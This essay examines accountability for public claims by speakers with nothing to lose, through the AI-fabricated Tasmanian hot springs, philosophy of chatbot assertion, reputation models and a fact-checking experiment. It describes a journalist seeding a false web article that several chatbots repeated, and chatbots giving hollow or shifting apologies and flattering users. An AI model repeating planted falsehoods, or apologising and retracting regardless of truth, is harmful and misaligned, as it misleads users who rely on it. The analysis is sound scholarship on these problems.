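# Accountability for public claims when the speaker has nothing to lose

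## What it means to answer for a public claim

Accountability for public claims means holding speakers to what they say in front of others. For example, a newspaper prints a correction, a court awards damages for libel, or readers stop listening to a pundit whose forecasts keep failing. This is usually thought to work because people can lose money, work or standing if they make false claims. That explanation fits a minister or a scientist better than an online account that can be opened and abandoned within a day, or an AI system, which draws no salary and, as far as anyone can show, feels no shame. Yet these speakers also publish claims under a name, and others can check and correct them. Does that make such speakers accountable even when they have nothing to lose? If it sometimes does, how can anyone distinguish real accountability from its outward signs?

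### One claim, three speakers

In July 2025, a blog post on the website of Tasmania Tours, an Australian tour operator, recommended the Weldborough Hot Springs. The town of Weldborough, about 110 kilometres from Launceston, has no hot springs. An AI tool had made them up. According to The Independent's *Tourists flock to fake hot springs created by AI*, the post promised "therapeutic minerals" and included AI-generated pictures, and a local hotel said that visitors turned up "in droves". By the time Ralphs (2026) covered the story for CNN at the end of January, the company had deleted the post.

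Suppose a travel columnist makes the same claim under her own name. Readers write in, her editor asks where she got it, and the paper prints a correction under the column. If she pretended to have bathed there, she may lose her job. Even if she keeps it, her next column will carry the same name, and some readers will remember the error.

The company's page was unsigned, so reporters went to the owner, Scott Hennessy. He told the Australian broadcaster ABC that "our AI has messed up completely". The New Daily (2026) reported that he had outsourced the marketing to a third party and normally reviewed each post, but was out of the country when this one went up. Hennessy had not written the claim himself, and he attributed it to a contractor and a piece of software. The deletion protected new readers but did nothing for people who had already planned the drive.

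A chatbot might make the claim in reply to a traveller who wants somewhere quiet to bathe. Saueurs (2026) noted in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* that people who plan trips with AI have already gone looking for fabricated sacred sites. If the traveller comes back and complains, the chatbot will probably apologise well, but it may recommend the same springs to the next traveller in a separate conversation.

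Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, deliberately got several chatbots to repeat a false claim about himself. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a South Dakota championship he had invented. Within a day, Newser reported, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the claim, while Anthropic's Claude was not. Germain then explained what he had done and why, under his own name, in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. His case is not typical, because he made the claim to test the chatbots, but he could give an account of it. A reader who saw the claim in three AI products could not easily have known that he was the source for all three.

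A claim is public if it is a statement of fact or a forecast that anyone can read and quote back to the speaker. A chatbot's answer to one traveller is not public until somebody posts it. A claim is attributable if it appears under a name or account where readers can find the speaker's other claims. The name need not be a legal one, and a pseudonym with ten years of posts makes a claim more attributable than a real name with none. A claim is correctable if other people can show it to be wrong and someone can amend it where readers will see the amendment. The columnist's claim meets all three conditions. The company's page was attributable to the company, though not to a writer, and deleting it silently was not a visible amendment. ChatGPT's answers appear under a name, but they are not attributable because readers cannot look up the answers it has given to everybody else.

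### Actor and forum

Accountability is a relation between parties rather than a property of a claim, and scholars have struggled to agree on which relation it is. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. They and other writers on AI draw on a definition by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration.

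*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability narrowly, in order to settle whether a given European official or agency is accountable at all. Under this definition, accountability is a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. A forum may be a single person, such as a journalist, or a body, such as a court. When the conduct is a public claim, the forum might be an editor, a judge, a panel of raters or the readers.

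This excludes much of what is called accountability. Publishing information is not enough, because it obliges nobody in particular to scrutinise it. Propaganda does not qualify either, because the audience cannot question it. Bovens is also wary of treating the general public as a forum, because it has no clear boundary and often lacks the means to judge or to sanction. For the columnist, then, a phone call from the editor counts for more as accountability than the annoyance of a thousand readers who never write in.

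Bovens says that an actor "may" face consequences. He holds that the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from volunteering information, but that nobody need ever impose one, so a columnist who has never made a mistake is still accountable. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone and still get wrongs put right. His examples range from fines to the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. They also include a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decision, which fits less well with the others because an amended decision need not hurt anybody. If amendment counts, an editor who can rewrite a false claim can impose a consequence even on a speaker with nothing to lose. But Bovens also includes the possibility of sanctions in his definition, so his account does not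 fully support either side of the argument.

Other writers define accountability more strictly. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, the political scientist James Fearon (2012) holds that one person is accountable to another only if the first is obliged to act on the other's behalf and the other can sanction or reward the first. Kun (2025) applies this strict view to AI in *Can AI be Accountable?*, writing that there is no accountability without sanction. He argues that understanding what an AI did gives its users no more power than they had before, while the threat of a sanction gets the responsible party to answer questions and accept the verdict.

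Kun's own model of the process makes the point less tidy. In it a forum asks for an explanation, discusses it, judges and sanctions, and then somebody updates the AI. But he also draws routes that run straight from the asking and the discussing to the update. On those routes the AI improves and nobody suffers anything. He says himself that reward and punishment are tools, and that the goal is better behaviour in future. It seems to follow that sanction is the usual way of getting there and perhaps the most reliable one, which is a weaker claim than the one he starts with. (Whether a response must be bad for the speaker to count as a sanction at all is a further dispute, among philosophers.)

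Bovens writes that the actor must "feel obliged" to come forward. His actors include agencies and other organisations, which have no feelings, so the phrase can only mean that the actor is under an obligation it cannot dismiss, and it does not by itself exclude machines. Organisations also raise what he calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. A forum can treat the whole organisation as the actor, go to the person at the top, pick any member, or try to give each individual a fair share of the blame. In Tasmania, a tool, a contractor and an absent owner all contributed to one paragraph about hot springs, and reporters sensibly went to the person at the top. Hennessy was the principal, meaning the person or company that controls a speaker and can be made to answer for it.

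### Five things accountability can do

People who disagree about whether a speaker with nothing to lose can be accountable often have different purposes in mind. Accountability has at least five purposes, and they do not all require the same kind of speaker.

Deterrence is the effect of an expected loss on what a speaker chooses to say. The columnist checks that the springs exist because she dreads the correction. Deterrence by definition requires someone who can lose something, though that may be the principal rather than the speaker. Hennessy presumably reviewed each post because the business on the page was Hennessy's own.

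Selection is the effect of listeners relying less on sources that have been wrong, and it doesn't depend on what those sources feel or want. For it to work, listeners have to remember which sources were wrong and have others to turn to, while the speaker needs only a name that doesn't change.

Repair of the record asks even less. An editor can fix an encyclopaedia article whose author died years ago.

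Redress means making good the harm that a false claim did. A person who drove to Weldborough for nothing might want the petrol money back. Somebody has to pay, but it need not be whoever wrote the post, and the payment need not be a punishment. Cranefield and Oren, drawing on work about public services, list correcting the error and compensating for harm as remedies separate from sanctioning the people responsible.

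That leaves answerability, the duty to give reasons for a claim when challenged or else withdraw it, which is the hardest to classify. A speaker can give reasons without having anything at stake, but if nothing happens to a speaker who ignores the challenge, it is unclear what the duty amounts to. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge (2008) suggests one answer in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*. She contrasts a model in which voters keep representatives in line through monitoring and sanctions with one in which they choose representatives who want the same things they do. (Her "selection" happens beforehand and depends on motives, so it is related to the selection described above but not identical.) Giving reasons belongs to the second model, which Mansbridge says is possible when the two parties have similar objectives. A voter may have grounds to believe that a candidate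 shares their objectives, but a reader seldom has grounds to believe this of an anonymous account, and a chatbot's reasons may be no better than its original answer. For speakers like these, answerability probably needs a principal, or a forum with the power to take the claim down if it gets no good reasons.

### Reputation as a threat and as information

Reputation can deter people because they want to protect it, but economists have long noticed that the word also covers a second mechanism. *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) separates the expectation that someone will *do* something, which rests on the threat of ending a relationship, from the belief that someone *is* something, which rests on evidence.

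His model of the threat is short enough to give in full. A seller can spend an effort *e* to make a product that works. A working product is worth 1 to the buyer, who cannot see the effort before paying. If they deal once, the seller saves the effort and the buyer, expecting this, pays nothing. If they deal again and again, buyers can refuse to pay anything more after the first failure. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value the seller puts today on a unit of money due next period. An honest seller earns 1 − *e* in every period, worth (1 − *e*)/(1 − δ) in all. A cheat earns 1 once and nothing afterwards. Honesty pays when

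(1 − *e*)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which is the same as δ ≥ *e*.

The same reasoning applies to claims as to products. If checking a story costs 0.3 of what a trusted story earns, a source will check as long as δ, the value it places on the next period relative to the present one, is at least 0.3. A speaker that cares nothing for the next period has a δ of 0, so the threat of losing trust won't make it check if checking costs anything.

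*Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) describes the pure form of the other mechanism, which contains neither *e* nor δ. The seller has no control over how the transaction turns out, and buyers learn what they are dealing with. The paper's example is the film *Gigli*, which neither economist had seen. Its quality was fixed and it had nothing to lose, but it still had a reputation, and they stayed away because other people's reports were largely bad.

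Some invented numbers show how this works for claims. A listener meets a new source and gives even odds that it is good, meaning right 90% of the time, or poor, meaning right 60% of the time. Her trust in its next claim is the average of the two, 75%. The claim turns out to be false. A good source makes a false claim 10% of the time and a poor one 40% of the time, so the chance that this source is good falls to

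(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%.

Her trust in the next claim is now 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60%, or 66%. She did not need to know whether the source regretted the false claim or was capable of regret. The source regains her trust slowly, because a false claim divides the odds that it is good by four, while a true one multiplies them by only one and a half. It needs four true claims in a row to get back to where it began.

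This kind of reputation works only if the listener finds out that the claim was false. Even then, losing nine points of trust changes nothing if she has no other source. The calculation also assumes that the source stays the same. A company that replaces the model behind a chatbot keeps the name, but the record under that name describes the old model.

The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel (2024) is pessimistic about how well people learn from records in practice. He thinks that biases in who takes part and in what they are willing to say distort reputational information, making it far less reliable than the traditional view assumes. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and got a more optimistic result. After 25 transactions, buyers could tell which type of seller they had with a likelihood above 95%, even though the ratings were biased. Both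 can be right, because a buyer on eBay receives the parcel and knows whether it disappointed her, while many people who read a false claim never find out that it was false.

An earlier eBay study gives more reason to doubt that selection is enough on its own. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that when the site made its ratings more transparent, outcomes improved mainly because of a fall in moral hazard, the economists' term for slacking when nobody can see. Sellers with poor ratings started behaving better. So some of the benefit that people credit to informed choice may come from sellers' fear of it, which a speaker with nothing to lose would not feel. Bovens also gives an example of deterrence with hardly any selection, the reverse of *Gigli*. When the Dutch and British authorities put school inspection reports online, there was little evidence that many parents acted on them, yet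 head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves.

### Five questions and a test

Because these jobs come apart, asking whether a speaker is "accountable", yes or no, gets muddled answers. Five narrower questions do better.

1. **What would it cost to shed the name?** If names are free, Cabral points out, a seller can cheat, disappear and come back as a stranger, and the threat in his model collapses. The source in the example above would gain as well, since a new name takes it from 66% back to 75%, at least until listeners learn to distrust new names.
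2. **Can someone the speaker did not choose show the claim false?** Anyone could drive to Weldborough. An author who picks his own reviewers, or who makes claims that nobody can check, has no forum in Bovens's sense.
3. **Does anyone then rely on the speaker less?** A drop in some published score is not enough if the same people go on reading and repeating the source.
4. **Does that change what the speaker or its principal says next?** The change may come from fear, or it may come from somebody fixing the fault. Bovens counts learning among the main purposes of accountability, though he expects the possibility of sanctions to prompt it.
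5. **Does the correction reach those who relied on the claim?** The hot springs post does badly here. News coverage may have reached some of the people it misled, but the deletion could not.

A speaker can do well on some of these and badly on others, and the pattern is more informative than a total. Readers still need a quick way to spot accountability that exists only in appearance, with a name at the top and a corrections policy at the bottom. A rule of thumb, which is not a definition and does not come from the works above, is that *the accountability is mere appearance if nothing later would have differed had the claim been false*.

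A speaker answers for a claim only if something would change for the speaker, its principal, the listeners or the record if the claim were false. If the chatbot apologises just as readily to a user who objects to a true answer, its apology does not depend on the truth of the claim and should not count as answering for it. Similarly, a columnist whose readers leave her over any unwelcome claim, true or false, has a great deal to lose but is not answering for accuracy. The Weldborough post only just meets the condition. It was false, and because people had gone to look, the owner eventually had to explain himself and the page came down.

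The test is easy to pass, since the difference may be small or may come too late to help anyone. It is also hard to run, because a claim is either true or false and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. In practice, researchers can compare what happens to similar speakers after claims that hold up and after claims that do not. A better method is to find a setting where somebody changed the chance of getting caught and nothing else.

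## Must a speaker be able to lose something? The dispute over chatbots and assertion

Experiments of that kind can show whether people take more care when they are more likely to be exposed, but not whether a speaker that cannot be threatened has made a claim at all. Several philosophers think it has not. In their view, a chatbot that recommends the Weldborough Hot Springs has produced a sentence without asserting anything, because asserting means putting something of one's own at risk. If they are right, chatbots make no claims and so have none to answer for.

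### Assertion as a liability

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American pragmatist, held in the early 1900s that someone who asserts a proposition becomes liable to the penalties of social law, or at least of moral law, if it proves false and he has no good excuse. He explained assertion through its most solemn form, the oath before a magistrate. A witness may swear to the same words he used with his neighbours the night before, but the oath adds a penalty if they are false.

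Robert Brandom, in *Asserting* (1983), described the liability differently. A person who asserts something licenses others to repeat it and rely on it, and takes on a duty to justify it if anyone objects. A listener who has repeated the claim can refer objections to the person she heard it from. If that person cannot justify the claim, it loses its authority and others are no longer entitled to rely on it. This penalty involves no fine or shame. Since listeners grant and withdraw this authority, they could do the same with a chatbot, though whether the chatbot would be any worse off is a separate question.

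The philosopher Neri Marsili divides a speaker's commitment to a claim into two parts. *Accountability*, in his narrow sense, means that others may criticise or penalise the speaker if the claim is false. *Discursive responsibility*, another name for answerability, means that the speaker must offer reasons when someone challenges the claim. A speaker might manage only one of these. Chatbots readily give reasons on request but have trouble with accountability.

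Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, makes a stronger demand in *Skin in the Game* (2018). His claim is about trust rather than the meaning of "assert." He says readers should not take advice from people who advise for a living unless those people are penalized for bad advice. He gives two reasons, which support different conclusions. The first is deterrence, since people who share the risk take more care. He also argues from selection, saying that systems improve by losing their bad parts. A restaurant that poisons its customers closes, and the town's food improves whether or not the owner has learned anything. Customers can drop a bad source in the same way, even if it has never risked anything.

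Taleb's demand seems too strong as a general rule, since people trust thermometers, which have nothing to lose. It also doesn't protect people from an adviser who has a stake in being believed, such as an investor who praises the shares he is about to sell.

### The argument that chatbots cannot assert

The most careful version of the liability view as applied to machines comes from Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

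1. An entity can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can sanction it.
2. Those agents can sanction it only if they keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it.
3. Nothing can be good or bad for an entity that has no interests.
4. Present chatbots have no interests.

It follows that present chatbots cannot assert.

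An output has a descriptive function if its job is to be true or informative. The outputs of a language model trained only to predict the next word lack this function, because their job is to be probable. Butlin and Viebahn accept that further training for correctness, or for "groundedness" in sources, may give a model's outputs a descriptive function. Their objection therefore differs from the familiar one that a chatbot merely parrots its training data.

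They require sanctions because they regard assertion as a social practice governed by norms. Nobody is playing chess unless the rules of chess are in force, and they think that the norms of assertion are in force for a speaker only if others can respond when the speaker breaks them. On the first condition for this, they think chatbots pass, since people can keep track of how often a given chatbot is right. On the second they think some may pass, because human ratings of a model's answers shape its behaviour during training. (This is generous. Most of that rating happens before release. A reader who catches a released chatbot in an error, and trusts it less from then on, has no effect on it unless the company collects her complaint and trains on it.)

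Chatbots fail the third condition. The prepublication version of the paper uses the example of a thermometer with a feedback button to show why the first two conditions are not enough. Williams and Bayne (2024) quote this version at length in *Chatting with Bots*. Users press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its credibility and it adjusts to their verdicts, but hardly anyone would say that it asserts the temperature or that its users have punished it. Butlin and Viebahn's explanation is that none of this is bad for the thermometer. They say the same of two chatbots, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow.

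The fourth premise is probably the weakest, because it comes with no theory of interests, only the suggestion that a system would need to be conscious or to care about some properties of itself or its surroundings. It is unclear how much "care" requires. An AI agent that keeps revising a program until it passes its tests acts as though it cared about the tests. If that is enough, some current systems may have interests. If caring has to involve feeling, only conscious systems can care, and nobody knows how to detect consciousness in a machine. LaMDA and Sparrow are also old systems, so a verdict on them does not automatically apply to newer ones.

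Another reply is to accept that chatbots have no interests and question what follows for public claims. People read the post about Weldborough and drove there, even if "assertion" is the wrong word for it.

### Speaking for somebody else

An obvious candidate for a speaker who can lose something is the person or organization the machine speaks for. In 2013, Philip Nickel, a philosopher of technology, compared artificial speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The girl does the talking, but the father makes the request and is responsible for it. In 2022, Mitchell Green and Jan Michel gave the example of an AI system that issues traffic fines for a police department. The department takes responsibility for the system's output, so the fines are the department's speech acts. In this arrangement, which philosophers call proxy assertion, the father and the police department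 are the principals.

Williams and Bayne see two difficulties with treating a chatbot as a proxy. In an ordinary conversation with a general-purpose chatbot, nobody has read the answer in advance or given it blanket approval, so it is hard to say who the principal is. Even where there is a principal, a proxy can be either a spokesman who reads out a prepared statement and adds nothing to it, or one who is free to interpret his employer's views. The second kind makes his own claims about what the employer thinks, and others can blame him if he gets them wrong. A chatbot that writes its own sentences looks more like this second spokesman, but he needs understanding and something to lose, and the appeal to proxies was supposed to avoid requiring these of the chatbot. Williams and Bayne take this dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn, who nevertheless accept that people can use AI systems to make proxy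 assertions.

Guido Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, takes the first difficulty much further. He imagines Alexa 2.0, an assistant that runs the house, chats with its owner and goes on learning after it is sold. If the owner orders chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes her an apology, because the assistant only took her order. Amazon would also have to answer for racist remarks. But suppose the assistant says the sun is shining when it is raining, or agrees to switch the oven on at six and then doesn't. Löhr thinks that complaining to Amazon would be misplaced. The device is not defective, since making mistakes is part of how it learns, and no engineer chose or could have predicted what it said.

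Philosophers have discussed "responsibility gaps" of this sort since 2004, when Andreas Matthias described a self-teaching lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor and makes him miss a meeting. Löhr's gap differs because it concerns responsibility to a particular person. A careless driver answers to the whole community, but someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sunday has an obligation to that friend to be right. No company can take over that obligation, he argues, and the chatbot does not seem capable of having it. People must therefore either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots, which he prefers, or admit that they have no words for what chatbots do.

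Löhr is right that an apology from head office would be an odd response to a wrong weather report, but that does not clear the company of responsibility. If the seller can excuse every error by saying that the product is still learning, it profits from a chatbot that sounds confident while customers bear the consequences of its errors. Courts in Germany and Canada have been less lenient. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads two recent rulings, one of them under appeal, as in effect making companies strictly liable for what chatbots say on the companies' websites.

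The gap is also narrower for public claims than for private conversation, because someone usually set up the account or published the chatbot's answer on a page, and that person or company has adopted the claim. Löhr's cases are hard because the assistant and its owner are alone in a kitchen, whereas Hennessy was behind the Weldborough post. But the proxy view offers no principal for an account that nobody will admit to running.

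### Toddlers and make-believe

Williams and Bayne would drop the assumption that a speaker either asserts or does not. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when her father asks what she did today is doing something like asserting. But she may not grasp the norms involved, and losing credibility is not bad for her in any robust sense. They call this proto-assertion and place chatbots in the same broad category, with a different mix of abilities. Chatbots defend their statements, usually avoid contradicting themselves and retract claims when challenged, all of which toddlers do badly.

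They also cite evidence of something like belief. In two LLaMA models, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This weakens the comparison with a talking clock, though it is far from proof that a chatbot believes what it writes.

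The toddler example is a real problem for anyone who holds that speakers must be able to lose something personally in order to assert anything. It is less useful for deciding who should answer for a false claim. When a small child repeats something untrue to a neighbour, the neighbour goes to the parents.

By contrast, Mallory (2023) holds in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot's output literally means nothing, because no intention to communicate lies behind it and the chatbot is not following the conventions of a language. People who use it are playing a kind of make-believe, often without noticing, but they can still learn about the world from it. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot does not believe that Italy is a boot, but the listener learns where Crotone is. Similarly, a user who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou"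 learns what the capital is, although in Mallory's view nobody has told her anything.

This makes a chatbot a sort of instrument, a comparison that a later chapter, Mallory (2025), makes in its title, *Large Language models are stochastic measuring devices*. The comparison works well for selection, since the listener who cut her trust in a source from 75% to 66% after one false claim could make the same calculation for a barometer. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, reaches a similar position by a different argument, proposing that philosophers model AI systems as if they were human witnesses and use words such as "testimony" only within the model.

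Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator. The difference also matters for accountability, because a user can at least ask a chatbot, unlike a calculator, why it gave an answer. The way chatbots respond when someone tells them they were wrong is the best evidence of whether such replies are worth having.

### What a chatbot's apology is worth

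*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) reports an exchange with Microsoft Copilot from October 2024. The user began by saying that an earlier answer had been wrong and had cost them $130, but did not say what the answer was about. Copilot apologised before finding out which claim was wrong. It replied that it was really sorry, that the user's trust was important to it, and that it would like to know the topic.

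In another exchange, a user asked a chatbot running on Meta's Llama model to link to its sources. It refused and, when asked why, cited copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse the sources. The user said this made no sense, and the chatbot withdrew both explanations, gave a third about its training data and apologised again. The exchange had the form that answerability requires, a challenge followed by a retraction. But the third explanation came from the same process as the first two, and the user could not tell whether it was any better.

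Magnus and colleagues compare such apologies with a list of twelve features that the philosopher Nick Smith finds in the weightiest human apologies. For example, the speaker accepts blame that is really hers, commits to reforming and making amends, and feels sorrow or guilt. A bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold has two or three of the twelve, and Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot's apology has few more. But Smith treats his list as an ideal, so an apology that falls short of it is not necessarily fake.

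They support the stronger conclusion by arguing that a speaker apologises in the first person, and that a chatbot's "I" merely echoes other people's. They add that a chatbot cannot make plans or sustain a relationship, partly because many chatbots forget each conversation when it closes. The point about memory is weaker, because it concerns a product feature that they concede better versions already have.

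Make-believe does not make a chatbot's apology informative either. Pretending that "Ouagadougou" is an assertion leads a user to a fact about Burkina Faso, but pretending that "I'm sorry" is sincere leads her only to further pretences about the chatbot. According to Magnus and colleagues, though, a chatbot's apologies would give the user information about the world if it apologised more for graver errors, refused to apologise when it had been right, and credibly signalled that it would avoid the error in future.

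For public claims, that exception may matter more than the rule. A reader who sees a correction mostly wants to know whether the claim was false and which of the source's other claims to doubt. A columnist's remorse is welcome partly because it helps answer both questions. Magnus and colleagues say that a chatbot that happens to do better after apologising has not had a change of heart. This is surely right, but a reader who needs an accurate source could accept that.

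### Could retraining count as a sanction?

Companies do respond to false claims by retraining or withdrawing the model, but Butlin and Viebahn seem right that neither response sanctions the model. Retraining is repair, and withdrawal is the owner choosing which models to keep. If any negative response that changes later behaviour were a sanction, a ship's officer who resets a faulty barometer would be sanctioning the barometer, and the term would be too broad to be useful. Retraining or withdrawal may cost the company money, but that sanctions the company rather than the model.

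Williams and Bayne think the chatbot still differs from the barometer, because the self-correcting thermometer cannot defend or explain its readings. They add that if an engineer gave the thermometer those abilities, and some understanding of what it displayed, the intuition that it asserts nothing would begin to weaken.

The button on the thermometer registers only that somebody pressed it, not whether the complaint was fair. A prankster can trigger a recalibration as easily as a physicist can, whereas a speaker who responds to reasons would accept the physicist's correction but not the prankster's. Training on users' approval can have the same defect, because a low rating may record only that somebody was displeased. Bell lists language models' tendency to flatter their users among the factors relevant to whether anyone is justified in relying on them.

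This difference can be measured without settling whether the speaker has interests. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's claims are false, and a user challenges all of them with the same bare "Are you sure?" If the chatbot withdraws 90% of its false claims and 60% of its true ones, the chance that a withdrawn claim was false is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%.

The user has learned little, since the chance that the claim was false was already 20% before she asked. If a second chatbot withdraws 90% of its false claims but only 10% of its true ones, the chance that a withdrawn claim is false is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%. The second chatbot has no more to lose than the first, but its retractions are much stronger evidence of error. If a politician never retracts anything, his standing by a claim is no evidence that it is true, even though he has plenty to lose.

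So responsiveness to reasons distinguishes a good chatbot from a barometer, but it doesn't make retraining a punishment. A chatbot that responds to reasons has Marsili's discursive responsibility, or something close to it, but not accountability in his sense. A worry about motive remains, because a person who could lose her reputation always has a reason to keep responding well, even when nobody is checking. The chatbot has only whatever disposition its training gave it, and users have to test for that repeatedly.

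### The dying witness

English law has long dealt with speakers whom no worldly penalty can reach. In 1789 the Old Bailey tried William Woodcock for the murder of his wife, who had described the attack to a magistrate and then died of her injuries. Nobody could cross-examine her, or prosecute her if she had lied. The court still let the jury hear her statement. Lord Chief Baron Eyre explained that the law admits the words of people who have lost all hope of living because "every motive to falsehood is silenced" and the most powerful considerations move them to tell the truth. He thought their situation as binding as an oath.

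The powerful considerations in Eyre's explanation were religious. A court that expected God to judge the dying thought they still had something to lose, so in that respect *R v Woodcock* fits Peirce's account of assertion rather well. Eyre's remark about motives is more interesting, because he counted it in a dying woman's favour that she could not profit from a lie.

Some people doubted this. James Fitzjames Stephen, a judge who had served in India, reported in his history of English criminal law (1883) that mortally wounded men in the Punjab were said to name all their hereditary enemies as their attackers. He also quoted a man from Madras who asked what motive anyone could have for telling the truth when dying.

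Both views make sense once the motives are separated. Let *g* be what a speaker gains from a successful lie, *L* what the speaker loses if listeners discover that a claim is false, and *p* the chance that they do. Ignoring conscience, lying pays when

*g* > *pL*.

Now suppose that checking a claim costs *c* and lowers the chance of its being false by *r*. Checking pays when

*c* < *rpL*.

If *L* is zero, self-interest gives a speaker no reason to check a claim when checking takes any effort, and a reason to lie whenever there is anything to gain. Eyre assumed that *g* was also zero, but it was not for Stephen's wounded men, who still had an enemy to hurt. Having nothing to lose makes a speaker more trustworthy only if the speaker also has nothing to gain, and even then it removes a reason to deceive without providing any reason to be careful.

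Carelessness mattered less in Woodcock's trial because the victim had been present at the attack and had nothing to look up. Later English judges confined the exception to trials for the killing itself and to statements about the cause of death, which is roughly what a dying person can describe without research. A chatbot asked about hot springs in north-east Tasmania does have to look things up, and the effort of checking is most of the problem.

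A reader also cannot assume that a chatbot's *g* is zero just because it has no enemies and cannot take a bribe. Its owner may profit from answers that keep people talking, a tour operator profits from bookings, and training that rewards pleasing answers can produce a system that behaves as though it gained from giving them. It is often more useful to ask who gains from a chatbot's claim than to ask what the chatbot could lose.

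### An unusually repeated game

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has a different view of what is at stake for a chatbot. In January 2026 it published a constitution, a document describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic argues for honesty partly because Claude talks to so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game", so a lie that looks justified in one conversation can badly damage trust in Claude afterwards.

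The arithmetic supports this. Suppose each deceptive answer has a one in 100,000 chance of being discovered. A person who tells one such lie will almost certainly get away with it. But an AI system can talk to more people under one name than any human adviser ever has. If it gives the same deceptive answer in a million separate conversations, it will be caught ten times on average, and its chance of never being caught is about 1 in 22,000.

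In Cabral's model of reputation, a threat works only on someone who values the next period. A single conversation with Claude has no next period, because it ends. A particular version of the model has a short future before Anthropic replaces it. The name "Claude" lasts longer, but Anthropic's shareholders ultimately earn the money from it. If the argument appeals to a loss that would be bad for Claude itself, it must assume that Claude has the interests that Butlin and Viebahn say chatbots lack, and Anthropic says in Claude's constitution that it is uncertain whether Claude has any. The public would also lose something if people could no longer rely on a source they had found useful. That loss gives Claude a reason to be honest only if it already cares about other people, in which case the reason is not a threat.

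The argument works best as advice to Anthropic. The company has a future to protect, and it can train Claude to value lasting trust whether or not Claude would suffer from losing it. This resembles Mansbridge's second model of representation, in which voters pick someone who already wants what they want, except that Anthropic is trying to create such a candidate rather than choose one. Anthropic may have replaced the model that lied by the time outsiders discover the lie, which would leave only the company to bear the loss of trust.

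## Legislators warned that fact-checkers were watching

Unlike a chatbot, a state legislator has a seat and a salary to lose, perhaps some hope of reaching Congress, and usually an opponent who would use her mistakes against her. If fear for a reputation makes anyone careful, it should make her careful. Comparing states with and without fact-checkers is a poor way to test this, because fact-checkers may set up where politicians already lie a lot or where they already take some pride in accuracy, and either pattern would distort the results.

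In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, the political scientists Nyhan and Reifler (2014) avoided this problem by writing to the politicians and leaving the fact-checkers' work unchanged.

### Three letters before an election

PolitiFact is an American fact-checking organisation that rates politicians' statements on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire". In 2012 it had affiliates in eleven states. Nyhan and Reifler left out the two states where they worked and randomly divided 1,169 legislators from the other nine into three groups of about 390. They balanced the groups for party, chamber, fundraising, past vote share and whether PolitiFact had rated the legislator before.

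Three times between late August and mid-October, the researchers sent warning letters to each legislator in the first group, at both the state capitol and the home district. They pointed out that PolitiFact had an affiliate in the state and wrote that "politicians who lie put their reputations and careers at risk," but only if somebody exposes the lie. They enclosed two "pants on fire" verdicts from Georgia as examples of what a legislator might expect, and listed questions they hoped to study, such as whether legislators would lose their seats over a false statement.

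The second group got placebo letters, in which the same researchers said they were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements but didn't mention fact-checkers or consequences. People often behave better when they know they are being studied, and the researchers used this group to measure how much of any improvement came from that alone. The third group got no letter.

At most, the warnings changed how likely legislators thought a bad rating was (the *p* from the discussion of dying witnesses) or how damaging they thought it would be (the *L*). They did not change the actual chance that PolitiFact would check anyone.

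The legislators seem to have disliked the warnings. Each letter came with a prepaid postcard to acknowledge receipt, which 34% of the placebo group returned, compared with 21% of those who got the warning. Two legislators complained to an ethics board, and the researchers stopped writing to them.

### Twenty-seven legislators

Nyhan and Reifler could not check everything that 1,169 legislators said during a campaign, so they counted those whose claims were publicly faulted between 24 August and election day on 6 November. One measure was a PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse. The other was a news article or blog post in which the writer or someone quoted challenged a specific factual claim. A research assistant who did not know which legislators had received which letters searched for these by combining the legislators' names with words like "hoodwink", "whopper" and "half-truth".

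| Legislators with... | Warned | Placebo or no letter |
|---|---|---|
| a negative PolitiFact rating | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) |
| a claim challenged in the press | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) |
| either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) |

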